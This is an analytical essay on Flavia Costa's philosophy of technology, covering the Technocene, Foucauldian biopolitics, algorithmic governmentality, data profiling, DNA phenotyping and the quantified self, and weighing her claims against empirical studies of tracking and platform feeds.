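# Flavia Costa on algorithms, platforms and life turned into data

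## What older ways of governing populations does Flavia Costa start from?

Flavia Costa is an Argentine social scientist and philosopher of technology. She is a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and an associate professor in the Informatics and Society seminar at the University of Buenos Aires, where she earned her doctorate. In the 1990s she helped found *Artefacto*, a journal of thought about technology, and she has translated the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben into Spanish. Her two main books are *Tecnoceno* (2021), on algorithms, biohackers and new ways of living, and *Vidas artificiales* (2026), on the passage from the COVID-19 pandemic to the spread of generative AI. *Funcionar y existir en el mundo*, Tejada Gómez's (2026) review of the second book for the newspaper *Perfil*, gives its subtitle as "Del accidente pandémico a las guerras de la IA" ("from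 the pandemic accident to the AI wars") in the text, but as "la técnica después del accidente" in the publication details. The first is more reliable because it also appears at the head of *La superinteligencia y la nube de humo* (2026), published in Revista Anfibia under Costa's own byline.

Costa argues that digital platforms use new tools to continue a way of governing people that took shape in Europe several centuries ago. She draws that older history from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian who lectured in the 1970s on how states came to manage the lives of their subjects. Rodríguez (2022), a colleague who has edited a book with Costa, notes in the review *Hacia un salto de escala en la imaginación social* that the central chapters of her book *Tecnoceno* roughly follow Foucault's three subjects: knowledge, power and the formation of the self.

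### The Technocene

Costa calls the present period the Technocene, meaning the time since about 1950 in which high-intensity, high-risk technologies made humans a force on the scale of the Earth. The word is a variation on "Anthropocene", which the chemist Paul Crutzen and the ecologist Eugene Stoermer proposed in 2000 for a geological epoch shaped by human activity. Costa did not coin the term and, in a later essay also titled *Tecnoceno*, credits the philosophers Peter Sloterdijk and Jean-Luc Nancy, who suggested it in 2015, the anthropologist Alf Hornborg, who used it that year, and the sociologist Hermínio Martins, who took it up soon afterwards.

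The date of 1950 rests on two kinds of evidence. The chemist Will Steffen and his team plotted social and environmental trends from 1750 onwards, including population, energy use, carbon dioxide emissions and ocean acidity, and almost every curve turns sharply upward around 1950. Geologists also found plutonium, caesium and other residues of nuclear testing in sediments around the world. In 2019 the working group on the question backed an Anthropocene beginning around 1950 by 29 votes to 4. The proposal failed at a higher level in 2024, and its leading advocates disputed the vote. In *¿Cómo hacemos de las ruinas el hogar?* (Costa and Santorcuato, 2024), a long published conversation, Costa replies that social scientists do not need the geologists' ruling, because the evidence of human impact stands either way. That seems right for her purposes, since her account of how people are governed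 does not depend on a formal geological boundary. But it does weaken one merit she claims for the word, its fit with the geologists' chronology.

Her own addition is to count information and communication technologies among the dangerous ones. Debates about the Anthropocene usually concern fossil fuels, nuclear residues and chemicals, and leave out cables, satellites and servers. Costa has two reasons for putting them in. Global finance, just-in-time production and instant communication all run on this equipment, so the jump to planetary scale could not have happened without it. The same equipment also supports industries of disinformation, which she regards as a high risk to democracy. The second reason stretches the word "risk" a good deal. A geologist can measure caesium in a core of mud, and nobody has an equally plain measure of damage to democratic life. (Other scholars prefer the name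 "Capitalocene", and Costa treats them as allies working on a neighbouring problem.)

### Two hypotheses about modernity

Costa became interested in technology before she turned to Foucault's politics of life. Héctor Schmucler, who created the Informatics and Society seminar, had returned from exile in Mexico convinced that technology was the great philosophical and cultural problem of the day. When the commercial internet reached Argentina in 1995, advertisements hailed a passage from the atom to the bit. The *Artefacto* group called this a fetish and wanted to study the political economy behind it, as Costa recalls in an interview with Osorio, Aulestia Calero and Carrera (2022), in *La historia del humano technités y la historia natural, biológica, cósmica*. Costa had already translated a text by Agamben, the first of his that she read, for the second issue of the group's journal in 1997.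 The full turn to the politics of life came with 2001, the year of the attacks on New York and Argentina's crisis. The group then read Agamben, Toni Negri and Paolo Virno as political philosophers and promoted Spanish translations of their books, some of them by its own members.

Her two hypotheses about modernity match these two stages. One is that life becomes ever more technical, and the other is that it becomes ever more an object of politics. *Tecnopolíticas digitales y gobierno de los públicos en el siglo XXI*, an article she wrote with the communication scholar Julián Mónaco, explains where each hypothesis comes from.

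The first belongs to a critical tradition that goes back to the decades after the industrial revolution and has never formed a school. Costa and Mónaco take from it the view that technology is an ethical and political matter because it changes how people live. Societies hand over decisions about energy, money and even the political system to technical apparatus. People carry implants and transplanted organs. They also learn who they are from machine data, in a way they could not without the machines. Costa adds the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that modern technology reduces everything that exists to a stock of material ready for use.

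The second hypothesis comes from Foucault, who describes modernity as a long process in which human lives, individually but above all collectively, became the central concern of politics. He called this form of power biopolitics.

Costa claims that the two processes cross, and her best example is egg freezing. Since 2014 Apple and Facebook have offered female employees egg storage, so that a woman can have a child at forty with the eggs she had at twenty-five. Laboratory techniques make this possible, but Costa explains the reason for doing it through "human capital", an idea that Foucault examined in the work of the economist Gary Becker and that treats a person's abilities as an investment to manage. Neoliberal politics, she says, intercepts the technical process and gives it an aim and a language it would not have by itself.

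The example shows how the pairing can be useful, though the two hypotheses are so broad that few modern practices would fall outside them. Costa is fairly open about this. Speaking to Torrano (2019), in *Habitamos una época marcada por un doble proceso de tecnificación y politización*, she lists rival descriptions of modernity, such as secularisation, individualism and bureaucratisation, and says she finds her own pair fruitful. The hypotheses offer a way of looking at modernity, and it is hard to imagine a finding that would refute them.

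### From territory to population

Costa and Mónaco, retelling Foucault's history, begin with the European monarchies. Sovereign power founded these states, and under the doctrine of "reason of state" its overriding concern was to win and keep territory for the prince. A ruler who thinks in terms of land misses facts about the people living on it, such as how many infants survive or how much the population could produce.

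Discipline works on a smaller object, the individual body. Foucault's familiar examples are the school, the barracks, the factory and the prison, where supervision and drill train people until they supervise themselves. Costa stresses this last step, in which people internalize the watching gaze and behave accordingly. She likes the anthropologist Paula Sibilia's comparison of discipline to the stake that a gardener ties to a plant to make it grow straight.

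In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, liberal thinkers who wanted to make the country more productive turned their attention to the population. They saw that it had a capacity to produce that anyone concerned only with the ownership of land would miss. The task of government became to coordinate people, territory and wealth, whose connection writers had begun to analyse in the seventeenth century. Costa and Mónaco follow Foucault in saying that the mechanisms and techniques of power changed along with the theory, and that the life of bodies and populations entered the calculations of the state.

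A government cannot command people to be healthy or hard-working, but it can arrange conditions so that they tend to act as it wants. "Governmentality" is the term for the kinds of reasoning and technique used to guide people's conduct rather than simply command it. A field of research maps these kinds period by period, along with the sort of person each one encourages. Costa will need this idea most, because a platform has no police and can seldom give an order.

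Each form of power in the sequence persists after the next one appears. Costa told Santorcuato that reason of state and liberalism are still in conflict, and that the conflict has been productive. One of her worries about AI is that automated systems might now settle that conflict by taking over decisions that parliaments and newspapers used to reach through argument.

Costa also draws on Agamben, whose thesis, in her summary, is that in the European West every politics of life brings a politics of death with it, because a power that protects some lives can also exclude others from protection. Foucault's biopolitics, by contrast, looks at first like a power that fosters life. Agamben's central figure is the *homo sacer* of archaic Roman law, a man guilty of so grave a crime that the sovereign placed him outside the law, after which anyone could kill him without committing an offence. Costa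 compares him to the outlaw on the "wanted, dead or alive" posters of Western films. On her reading, every human being is born under the law's protection, and particular political acts take it away from some of them.

It is less clear how much Costa's own theory relies on this thesis. When Osorio and colleagues asked whether technology changes the relation between life and death, she answered that she was not sure Agamben's power of exclusion had much to do with the technical power to create life. She said that Agamben writes about law, while she was looking at genetic engineering and synthetic biology. In that exchange, at least, she uses Agamben as a warning about what the government of life can become and still relies on Foucault to explain how it works day to day.

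### The government of publics

Foucault used the word "publics" for a population seen in terms of its opinions rather than its birth and death rates. The term covers its habits, fears, prejudices and demands, and everything else in it that education or a campaign can influence. Costa and Mónaco write a history of how experts have tried to govern publics, which they say nobody had done within the study of governmentality. This history is their most useful contribution to an argument about platforms, because it identifies predecessors of the data industry.

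The history begins in France at the end of the nineteenth century with Gabriel Tarde and Gustave Le Bon, who treated the public as something that can be influenced. In the first decades of the twentieth century, their work became a basis for the new professions of publicist and marketing expert, which worked on people's opinions, attitudes and emotions. Argentina's advertising agencies formed their association in 1933, and the country's marketing association followed in 1965. Costa and Mónaco also go back to the American research on mass communication, which is usually classed as social science, and read it as political theory about how to steer people. In a separate article, Mónaco has asked whether the "program analyzer" of Paul Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton, one of the instruments used in this research, is a lost forerunner of the "like". The device let radio listeners press a button to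 register approval or dislike during a programme.

The latest experts in this line are data scientists and user interface designers. Costa and Mónaco studied what these professions have brought to Argentine marketing and advertising over some fifteen years. They found that these experts address people less as prudent beings who weigh their interests, or as desiring beings with wants to awaken, and more as a "black box" that receives inputs and produces outputs. The model comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and feedback. Experts who use it need to know which stimulus tends to produce a click, but not why, so they concentrate on keeping people communicating and interacting.

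This is evidence about how a group of professions thinks, in one country and one line of business. A history of expertise cannot decide whether their techniques influence anyone, but it does show that, unlike in the age of the publicist, the public is now heavily involved in producing the data that others use to manage it. The Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns call this "algorithmic governmentality".

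### Below the body and beyond the species

Foucault's scheme covers two scales, the individual body and the population. Costa thinks technology and politics now reach two more, and she calls this a widening of the battlefield.

One of the new scales is smaller than a body and includes cells, tissues, organs, embryos, and the banks that hold blood, sperm and stem cells. Intensive technical care keeps this material "alive" outside anyone's body, sometimes for decades, and it can pass from one person to another. Costa regards this biology at a distance as new in the twentieth century. It also allows a form of control she calls programming. Unlike discipline, programming doesn't require people to internalize being watched, because it acts on genes and molecules. In Sibilia's comparison, the gardener no longer needs a stake once a geneticist has programmed the plant to grow straight. Costa's human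 example is a child whom parents conceive with a particular genetic makeup so that it can save a sick sibling.

The other new scale is larger than the species. It covers the relations of humans with other species, with the environment and even with outer space. The expertise comes from ecology, meteorology, environmental engineering and nuclear energy. Legal measures followed, including conventions on climate change and nuclear material and some attempts to regulate space. The nation state, once the largest scale of political thought, is now in the middle of the range. Synthetic biology connects the two new scales, for instance when a laboratory designs a bacterium to clean polluted water.

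The break with the past is more convincing at the smaller scale, which includes the regulation of frozen embryos, something that did not exist in the eighteenth century. At the larger scale, states were managing forests, herds and fisheries long before 1950, and it is mostly the reach of the effort that has changed.

The smaller scale also leads back to computing, because genetics and AI both describe their objects as information. Costa has long been interested in this coincidence. She told Torrano that the word means different things in the two fields, but she thinks their shared use of it reveals a habit of conceiving life itself as information, which both owe to twentieth-century science and to cybernetics in particular. Genetic databases bring the two fields together in practice by recording tissue taken from the body as strings of letters that a computer can search.

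## How do people's digital traces become a means of governing them?

Costa's answer begins with a short talk Foucault gave at the University of Vincennes in the late 1970s. In *Omnes et singulatim en el nuevo orden informacional*, Costa (2017) reads it as an early sketch of the present. Foucault thought the welfare state could no longer manage every conflict in society and would have to economise on power. It would mark out a few vulnerable zones where it tolerated no trouble, and relax everyday policing wherever intervening cost more than letting things happen. It would also spread a general information system through society, so it could step in wherever a danger appeared without watching each person all the time. The mass media would supply enough consensus for order to maintain itself. Foucault called the result an "apparent withdrawal" of power.

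Costa calls what grew out of that information system the "new informational order." She thinks it intensified in the 1970s, with molecular biology and the first personal computers, and that control of it shifted after 1992, when the US Congress let the country's research network connect to commercial ones. Telephone and internet companies then began to accumulate the kind of knowledge about individuals that Foucault had expected the state to hold.

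Much of this knowledge comes from data people leave behind while doing something else. In a passage of *Tecnoceno* that Rodríguez quotes, Costa says that "smart" technologies draw economic value from the remains and traces of people's movements through real and virtual space. When a driver uses the navigation app Waze to find a route, the company also learns where the driver goes and how fast. Card payments and workplace sensors leave similar traces, which companies store and, within the limits of national law, buy and sell. These records also have political value, because they can help a party look for voters or a police force look for a suspect.

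Rodríguez also links the apparent withdrawal of power to the decisions people now delegate to algorithms. When software sets the price of an insurance policy, no official gives an order and the customer has nobody to argue with. This goes beyond Foucault's talk, which was about a state saving itself effort. The withdrawal is still only apparent, since somebody chose the software and the data.

### Six steps, followed on one phone

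The best-known account of how digital traces become a means of governing people is Rouvroy and Berns's *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013). They define algorithmic governmentality as governing by automatically collecting and analysing mass data to model, anticipate and influence possible behaviour in advance. They divide it into three stages: capture, mining, and the use of profiles to act on behaviour. In *Tecnoceno*, Costa adds targeting, authentication and identification. Marta, an invented phone user in Buenos Aires, can illustrate all six.

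Governments, companies and scientists collect data by default, often before they know how they will use it. Rouvroy and Berns say that people leave these traces behind more than they hand them over, so consent plays little part. Marta's phone records a bus journey before dawn, a late purchase at a pharmacy and the number of seconds she spends on a video. Each record is cut off from its context and means almost nothing by itself.

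Data-mining software then searches the mass of records for correlations. The hypotheses come out of the data, whereas a traditional statistician starts with a hypothesis and tests it. The method also relates cases to one another rather than comparing each person with an average, as statistics did in the nineteenth century, when Adolphe Quetelet made the "average man" both a description and an ideal. If the software finds that people who travel before dawn, shop late and watch a certain kind of video often take out small loans, a lender can use that correlation without knowing why it exists.

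To show that such inferences can work, Costa cites a 2013 study in which the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues compared the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 volunteers with their questionnaire answers. Using an average of 68 likes per person, their model distinguished black from white users in 95 per cent of cases and Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent. Some of the clues had no obvious link to the trait, such as a liking for *The Godfather* among people with high IQ scores. The percentages make the model look a little better than it is, because they measure how often it can tell apart two people from different groups, which is easier than picking out the few members of a minority in a large crowd.

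**Profiling.** A profile is a set of probable traits. Marta now has one as a likely borrower, linked to her phone's advertising number but not yet to her name. Companies and authorities use profiles to anticipate what people will do, for example when they grant credit or price insurance. According to Rouvroy and Berns, these organisations would rather adjust a person's surroundings than give orders. Their example is a traveller who finds a flight from Brussels to Pisa for €180, looks elsewhere, and returns half an hour later to a price of €230, because the airline's site has classed the visitor as a "captive traveller". The price is €180 again on a different computer with a different internet address. Rouvroy and Berns don't name the airline, so their example is more useful as an explanation than as evidence of what airlines do.

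**Targeting.** A lender pays to reach likely borrowers in certain districts, so Marta sees an offer at the end of the month and her neighbour doesn't. Rodríguez lists targeting, together with segmentation and "microfocalisation", as the first of Costa's additions, but it adds the least because the third stage in Rouvroy and Berns already ends in action on behaviour. They also ask in one of their headings whether this is a government without a subject, "but not without a target".

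**Authentication** tests a person's claim about who they are. When Marta applies for the loan, the lender's app requires her to photograph her identity card and then her face, and checks that the two match.

**Identification** now lets the lender attach the journeys, purchases and profile to a name, an address and a face. It can also work in reverse, matching an unknown face on a camera to Marta. It shows whose traces these are even when the person has not said who they are.

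Real services seldom follow this order. Most people sign in to an account before an app captures much about them, so authentication often comes first. Rouvroy and Berns say that their three stages merge in practice, and Costa's six stages are also easier to defend as a list of things a system can do than as a sequence.

### From fragments back to a person

For Rouvroy and Berns, algorithmic governmentality uses data smaller than an individual, such as one click or one journey, to build profiles larger than an individual, which apply to anyone with similar data. It never requires people to give an account of themselves. It addresses them as potential fraudsters, consumers or promising pupils, and acts on them through these profiles instead of through the body or the conscience. In the English translation, *Algorithmic governmentality and prospects of emancipation*, they describe the danger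 as one of distance, because people have no relationship with their "statistical doubles" even though others use those doubles to act on them.

This makes ordinary privacy protection look misdirected. Rouvroy and Berns point out that the European rules of the time protected people from purely automated decisions only when the data concerned an identifiable person. But profiling can work on anonymous data, as in their example of an airline that doesn't need the traveller's name.

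The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze called a person in this condition a "dividual", an individual whom data systems break into pieces and recombine. Marta is a likely borrower in one database and an early commuter in another, and each piece can circulate without the rest. In Rodríguez's version, which Manzullo reports in *Poder e institución de lo social* (2026), the dividual is one stage in a longer process. The data scatter and are later reconnected with the individual from whom they supposedly came. Costa's account of authentication and identification describes how this reconnection happens.

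Costa explains why it matters that population data can be traced back to individuals with a Latin phrase, *omnes et singulatim*, "all and each", which Foucault used for the power of a shepherd who looks after both the whole flock and each sheep. A census is useful for overseeing a whole population but poor for overseeing each person in it. Costa writes that Facebook has more detailed information about each person than any national census ever obtained, has it in real time, and can trace it directly back to particular individuals. She calls statistics that can do this one of the Holy Grails of the informational order.

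Rouvroy and Berns do not rule out a return from the profile to the person. They say that the anonymity of data has become relative, and some of the profiles they describe are useless unless someone can act on a particular person. When an airport classes a passenger as a potential terrorist, a guard still has to stop that passenger. Costa's steps complete their account more than they contradict it.

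Costa disagrees more sharply with Rouvroy and Berns about neutrality. They call the new statistics "a-normative". In passages from *Tecnoceno* that Manzullo quotes, she answers that they overlook the "deep human mark" left by choosing one data source over another, or a predictive model over an explanatory one. She is right that these choices shape the result. But the term "a-normative" is easy to misunderstand, and Rouvroy and Berns's text partly corrects the misunderstanding. They use the term chiefly to mean that data mining does not refer to any average or general norm, and they had already said that machines carry their designers' intentions and expectations.

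### What a stray hair can reveal

People's bodies also leave traces, and Costa devotes half of her 2017 article to them. Forensic DNA analysis began in 1986 with the investigation into the murders of two 15-year-old girls in Leicestershire, England. It first cleared a suspect who had confessed to one of the murders. Police then tested the men in the area and eventually caught Colin Pitchfork, whom the screening had missed at first because a colleague gave blood in his place. The technique spread to paternity cases, disasters, and the investigation of crimes against humanity, so the tool Costa describes does more than control people.

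Ordinary DNA typing can establish that two samples come from the same person, but it is little help when the police have nothing to compare. In 2011 somebody murdered Candra Alston and her small daughter in Columbia, South Carolina, and detectives took DNA from more than 150 people without finding a match. In January 2015 they published a picture of a possible attacker that the company Parabon NanoLabs had produced from DNA found at the scene. This technique, DNA phenotyping, predicts what an unknown person looks like.

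The American artist Heather Dewey-Hagborg had by then been doing something similar in public. For *Stranger Visions* (2012–13) she picked up chewing gum, hairs and cigarette ends in public places and extracted DNA from them with the help of Genspace, a community laboratory in New York. She looked for sequences that give information about sex, ancestry, eye, hair and skin colour, and a few features such as nose width. A computer program turned the results into a face, which she 3D-printed in colour. Her next works offered a defence. *Invisible* (2014) is a pair of sprays, one to remove 99.5 per cent of the DNA on a surface and the other to hide the rest under unrelated genetic material.

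The portraits are poor likenesses. Dewey-Hagborg compares the resemblance to that of a distant cousin, and says a portrait is accurate only in so far as the person resembles an average for their genetic and ancestral traits. DNA can't show how someone has eaten or aged, or whether they have dyed their hair or had surgery. Costa says the portraits show what we might have been if life had never happened to us. They also complicate the story about statistics, in which data mining supposedly dispensed with the average man, because they put a face based on averages on a police notice. Costa also worries that estimates of "ancestry" bring back a half-hidden idea of race.

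An inaccurate portrait can still affect people. In 2015 the advertising agency Ogilvy used Parabon's technique for a Hong Kong campaign called *The Face of Litter*, which showed predicted portraits of litterers on posters and social media. The campaign could hardly shame the litterers if nobody could recognise them, but it could make passers-by think about what they leave behind. For Costa, what matters is whether a profile or portrait works. If it does, it can serve as a point of contact between power and a person even when it is "correct but not true", a phrase she adapts from Heidegger.

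Two details in Costa's account need updating. She wrote in 2017 that DNA has no markers for age. The sequence of letters has none, but laboratories can estimate age from chemical tags on the DNA that change over a lifetime. Investigators also no longer depend on a predicted face to find an unknown person. In 2018, police in California identified the "Golden State Killer" by comparing crime-scene DNA with profiles on a genealogy website and working through the family trees of distant relatives. This case supports Costa's argument better than the portraits do, because the relatives had uploaded their data voluntarily for another purpose and the search identified a specific person.

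In her later essay on the Technocene, Costa says that for a little over a decade it has been possible to cross-reference what people do online with biometric measurements of their bodies. Phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face show how close the two kinds of data have come. Behavioural data suggest what someone is likely to do, and a face or fingerprint identifies them. People can change their passwords and, with some effort, their habits, but they can't replace their faces if their biometric data leak. Costa establishes that the two kinds of data can be combined, but she doesn't measure how often companies or governments do this. Her genetic cases, which concern a few investigations and artworks, don't show that anyone routinely links DNA to browsing histories.

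### Police, courts and contracts

Older forms of power are still at work. People still go to prison, pay taxes and wait in offices for a stamp. Manzullo argues that algorithmic governmentality coexists with the state's discipline and sovereign commands, sometimes competing with them and sometimes assisting them. He adds that elected governments remain answerable for the outcome, while those who run the new systems have no comparable political responsibility.

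The objection is stronger against Rouvroy and Berns than against Costa. Rouvroy and Berns write that algorithmic governance "does away with institutions, with public debate", and that it seems to make disobedience impossible, since a person cannot break a correlation the way they can break a law. This may be true of the inner logic of a profiling system, but it is much too strong as a description of societies that use such systems, because courts can forbid a practice and parliaments can regulate it.

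Costa's text already allows for coexistence. She insists, following Foucault, that the withdrawal of power does not simply mean "less state", and she includes law enforcement agencies among the buyers of data. She also distinguishes two complementary regimes, a "chronic" surveillance that goes on all the time, often unnoticed, and the "acute" moment when someone wants to find a particular individual. The second is recognisably police work. Vilardo (2022), in *Apuntes para que la próxima tormenta no nos sorprenda*, makes the related point that in *Tecnoceno* Costa describes biopolitics as extending its reach, whereas the philosopher Byung-Chul Han announces a move from biopolitics to a "psychopolitics" of the mind.

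Costa's account also covers contract law. Rouvroy and Berns say that the system bypasses the reflective person, and Costa agrees about the profiling. But the terms and conditions of every app assume a very prudent user, who weighs each risk and understands the small print as well as a lawyer and the code as well as an engineer. Hardly anyone is like this, and Costa thinks the fiction mainly protects the company. Marta's loan still depends on that fiction, because the profile helped the lender to find her, but the lender needs a contract and a court to make her pay.

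If we accept this coexistence, we have to narrow the claim of novelty. Identification, the last of the six steps, is one of the oldest. In 1892 police in the province of Buenos Aires used Juan Vucetich's methods to solve a murder from a bloody fingerprint, and the Argentine state later put fingerprints on its citizens' identity documents. The state could therefore count everyone and identify each person long before the internet. But a fingerprint file contains almost nothing about how a person lives, and a clerk has to create it on purpose. Companies built up Marta's file from her bus journeys and shopping before anybody had a reason to look for her.

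## What does life measured in data do to how people see themselves and act?

Marta never sees the profile that marks her as a likely borrower, but she does see other data about herself, such as yesterday's step count and the number of likes on her last photograph. In the third chapter of *Tecnoceno*, which reworks part of her 2010 doctoral thesis, Costa asks how people live with such figures. She calls the result "infotechnological forms of life", ways of living organised around information and communication technologies.

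The book's definition, which Pugliese (2022) quotes in full in *El malestar digital en la cultura*, is that people interpret the world through these systems, which are now layered over much of biological life and have sometimes fused with it. Costa took the idea from the British sociologist Scott Lash, who wrote of "technological forms of life". She found "technological" imprecise because human life has been technical since people acquired language. She also avoids the idea that machines corrupt some original human essence. She told Osorio and colleagues that her aim is the classic sociological one of describing a way of life by contrast with the one before it.

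### Six features

Costa describes six features of this life. Three come from Lash: life at a distance, acceleration together with compression, and flattening.

Sociology began by asking how people could share a life at a distance once they no longer lived in close communities, and its classic answer was the state. Digital devices make distant contact much more frequent and extend it beyond national borders, and tissue banks let parts of the body live elsewhere. Life also speeds up, and more of it fits into less space. Costa adds "expansion" to these two changes, because a small phone stores a huge personal archive of photographs and videos.

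The three features she adds herself are new kinds of space, specialised and opaque knowledge, and surroundings full of sensors. The spaces include cyberspace, airports and shopping centres that look the same everywhere, and the patches of plastic waste in the oceans. She also mentions the more than 400 undersea cables that carry the internet, and Microsoft's servers on the seabed, a trial the company has since ended. Knowledge becomes so specialised that people cannot understand most of the systems they use every day. In her conversation with Santorcuato, she gives the example of astronomers, who are good at their work because they know how to use instruments such as the Hubble telescope, not because they process all its information themselves. Sensors turn more and more of what exists into data.

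The list is rather uneven. Ocean plastic matters, but it has little to do with how people understand themselves, whereas flattening has much more to do with it.

### Genes, serotonin and the image on the screen

Lash argues that modern thinkers explained things in two layers and placed the truth in the hidden one. They saw the economy beneath culture, the unconscious beneath conscious thought and the soul within the body. Flattening collapses these pairs into a single material layer. Costa's main example is mental distress. People used to look for its cause in the depths of the mind, and now they look for it in a hormone or in how the body makes serotonin. They describe themselves in medical terms, as coeliacs or heart patients. Costa calls this "somatic individuation", a phrase from the sociologist Nikolas Rose.

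Costa adds that the flattened body appears in two forms, the body of biomedicine and the visible body that people show on screens. On screens, people live under what the art critic Boris Groys calls an obligation to design oneself. Neither a gene nor a selfie points to an inner life behind it, even though only the selfie can be seen. Costa suggests, more tentatively, that communication is changing in the same direction, with more connection, less interpretation, and chains of emotional reactions in place of argument.

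Some evidence supports the biological half. Pescosolido and colleagues (2010), in *"A Disease Like Any Other"?*, found in American surveys that the share of people who attributed major depression to neurobiological causes rose from 54 per cent in 1996 to 67 per cent in 2006. Most of that decade came before the smartphone, however, so antidepressants and their advertising are a likelier cause than data. People also still use the language of psychological depth, and often discuss trauma and childhood attachment on the platforms said to have flattened the self.

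Accepting a biological explanation for depression can change how people see their prospects and treatment. *Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions of their depressive symptoms* (Kemp, Lickel and Deacon, 2014) reports an experiment in which students who had experienced depression took a sham test, and some were told that it had found a chemical imbalance. These students blamed themselves no less than the others did, but they were more pessimistic about recovering, had less confidence that they could manage their moods, and thought drugs more credible than psychotherapy. The explanation itself is weak. *The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research and finds no consistent evidence that low serotonin causes depression, though other psychiatrists disputed its methods. This weakness does not count against Costa,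 because she is describing what people take to be the truth about themselves.

### Are we our data?

The "quantified self" is the practice of knowing and managing oneself through measurements such as steps, sleep, heart rate or likes. The name comes from a group of enthusiasts that two editors of the magazine *Wired* started in California in 2007. Costa's remarks on the subject are brief and mostly questions. She asked Santorcuato whether we are our data, our online behaviour or our emotions. In her essay on the Technocene, she asks how much digitised data reveal about us once powerful AI systems have analysed them, and what framework they give us for understanding ourselves. She presents these questions as a research agenda and does not answer them.

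Zahrt and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets on Affect, Behavior, and Health*, gave 162 adults a smartwatch and secretly altered the step counts that some of them saw. People whose watches showed too few steps came to see themselves as less active. They also ate less healthily and had lower self-esteem, higher blood pressure and higher heart rates than people who saw accurate counts. This suggests that people do, to some extent, judge themselves by their data, even when the data are wrong. But the experiment lasted only a few weeks and dealt with one number, so it covered much less than a whole form of life.

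Tracking also has benefits that Costa hardly discusses. *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health* (Ferguson and colleagues, 2022) combined 39 earlier reviews covering almost 164,000 people. People with trackers walked about 1,800 more steps a day and lost about a kilogram. The effects on quality of life and other psychological outcomes were mostly small or uncertain. The extra walking is a real gain for someone who sits all day, and it is hard to describe simply as submission to a machine.

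Measurement can still make an activity less enjoyable. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin reported experiments in which people who saw a running count of their steps, or of the shapes they had coloured in, did more but enjoyed it less, because counting made the activity feel like work. This finding is closer to Costa's worry than anything in the reviews of trackers, which mainly cover whether people moved more.

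### The plant and the stake

Sibilia's comparison of a plant tied to a stake with one programmed to grow straight helps show what kind of power a tracker has. Programming does not require people to watch themselves, and Costa sees in it a new attitude to the body. She says our biological endowment is no longer a destiny but a draft that we can correct and improve.

In these terms the step counter is a stake. It works only if its owner looks at the number, feels it is too low and goes for a walk. A drug that changes someone's mood needs no such cooperation once taken. The quantified self therefore continues discipline, though people often buy the stake themselves. Costa's human example of programming, the child conceived to save a sick sibling, is also less of a break than "programming" suggests, because doctors choose among existing embryos and don't write the child's genes. Gene editing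 fits the word better. In 2025 American doctors treated a baby with an editing therapy made for his particular mutation.

Costa again uses human capital to explain why people should want to improve themselves without end. If the body is an investment, a low sleep score begins to look like neglect. Penchansky (2023), in *Tecnoceno. Algoritmos, biohackers y nuevas formas de vida*, quotes Costa describing people as ready "to programme and reprogramme" whatever seems inefficient or inadequate in them. A review published by IHU Unisinos (2023), a Brazilian Jesuit institute, describes how the drug, technology and neuroscience industries together add to this pressure. They encourage people to see the body as an unfinished design, and the chance to improve it becomes very hard to resist.

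Costa follows Rose in separating optimisation from older kinds of improvement, because optimisation aims at results nobody could reach without technology. Professional women had been postponing motherhood since the 1950s and 1960s, and she thinks the egg freezing that Apple and Facebook pay for optimises that delay.

The example explains why employers offer egg freezing better than it explains why women choose it. For *Ten pathways to elective egg freezing*, Inhorn and colleagues (2018) interviewed 150 women in the United States and Israel who had frozen their eggs. About 85 per cent had no partner, which was usually their reason for freezing them. They seldom did it to plan a career. Egg freezing is also less reliable than the word "optimise" implies. For *Fifteen years of autologous oocyte thaw outcomes*, Cascante and colleagues (2022) followed 543 patients of a New York clinic, and only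 39 per cent had a child from their thawed eggs. However, many had frozen their eggs in their late thirties, and the results were better for those who had done so when younger.

### People as black boxes

The data scientists and interface designers whom Costa and Mónaco studied treat people as black boxes, and in *Tecnoceno* Costa describes many technologies that aim to predict and direct people's behaviour, emotions and appetites. These claims are about what the experts are trying to do, not whether they succeed, and Costa and Mónaco write only that the data serve to "try to" manage people's lives.

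Costa and Mónaco mention Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that closed in 2018, as a scandal that made the subject urgent, but do not say that it changed any votes. The company got its data through a personality quiz that around 300,000 Facebook users installed. The quiz also collected information about their friends, and Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people. In 2020 the British Information Commissioner, whose staff had seized the company's servers, reported that the company's methods were common in the industry. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not helped to build the models, and some of its own staff doubted them. Nobody compared similar voters who did and did not receive its messages, so its effect on elections is unknown.

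In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested the underlying idea with survey experiments that matched political advertisements to different kinds of American. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, matching made them at least 70 per cent more persuasive on average than the alternatives, though this advantage appeared mostly on one of the two issues tested. Matching on more than one personal characteristic added no detectable benefit. A detailed file like Marta's may therefore be worth more to a lender than to a political campaign.

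Costa's claim looks stronger when the influence comes from what people see every day. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 American users of X before the 2024 election. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy up or down in their feeds. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and users who saw more felt colder, each by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small for one person, but a platform can make such a change for all its users at once.

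In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment on X, with almost 5,000 American users over seven weeks, published in 2026 as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several questions. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the activists it had led them to. Neither change affected which party people identified with. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no clear political effect from removing the algorithm, so the result may depend on the platform and the period.

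Both experiments support the idea that arranging people's surroundings can guide their conduct without an order. They don't show that the experts know each user intimately, because the researchers changed the feed by type of content or replaced one ranking with another.

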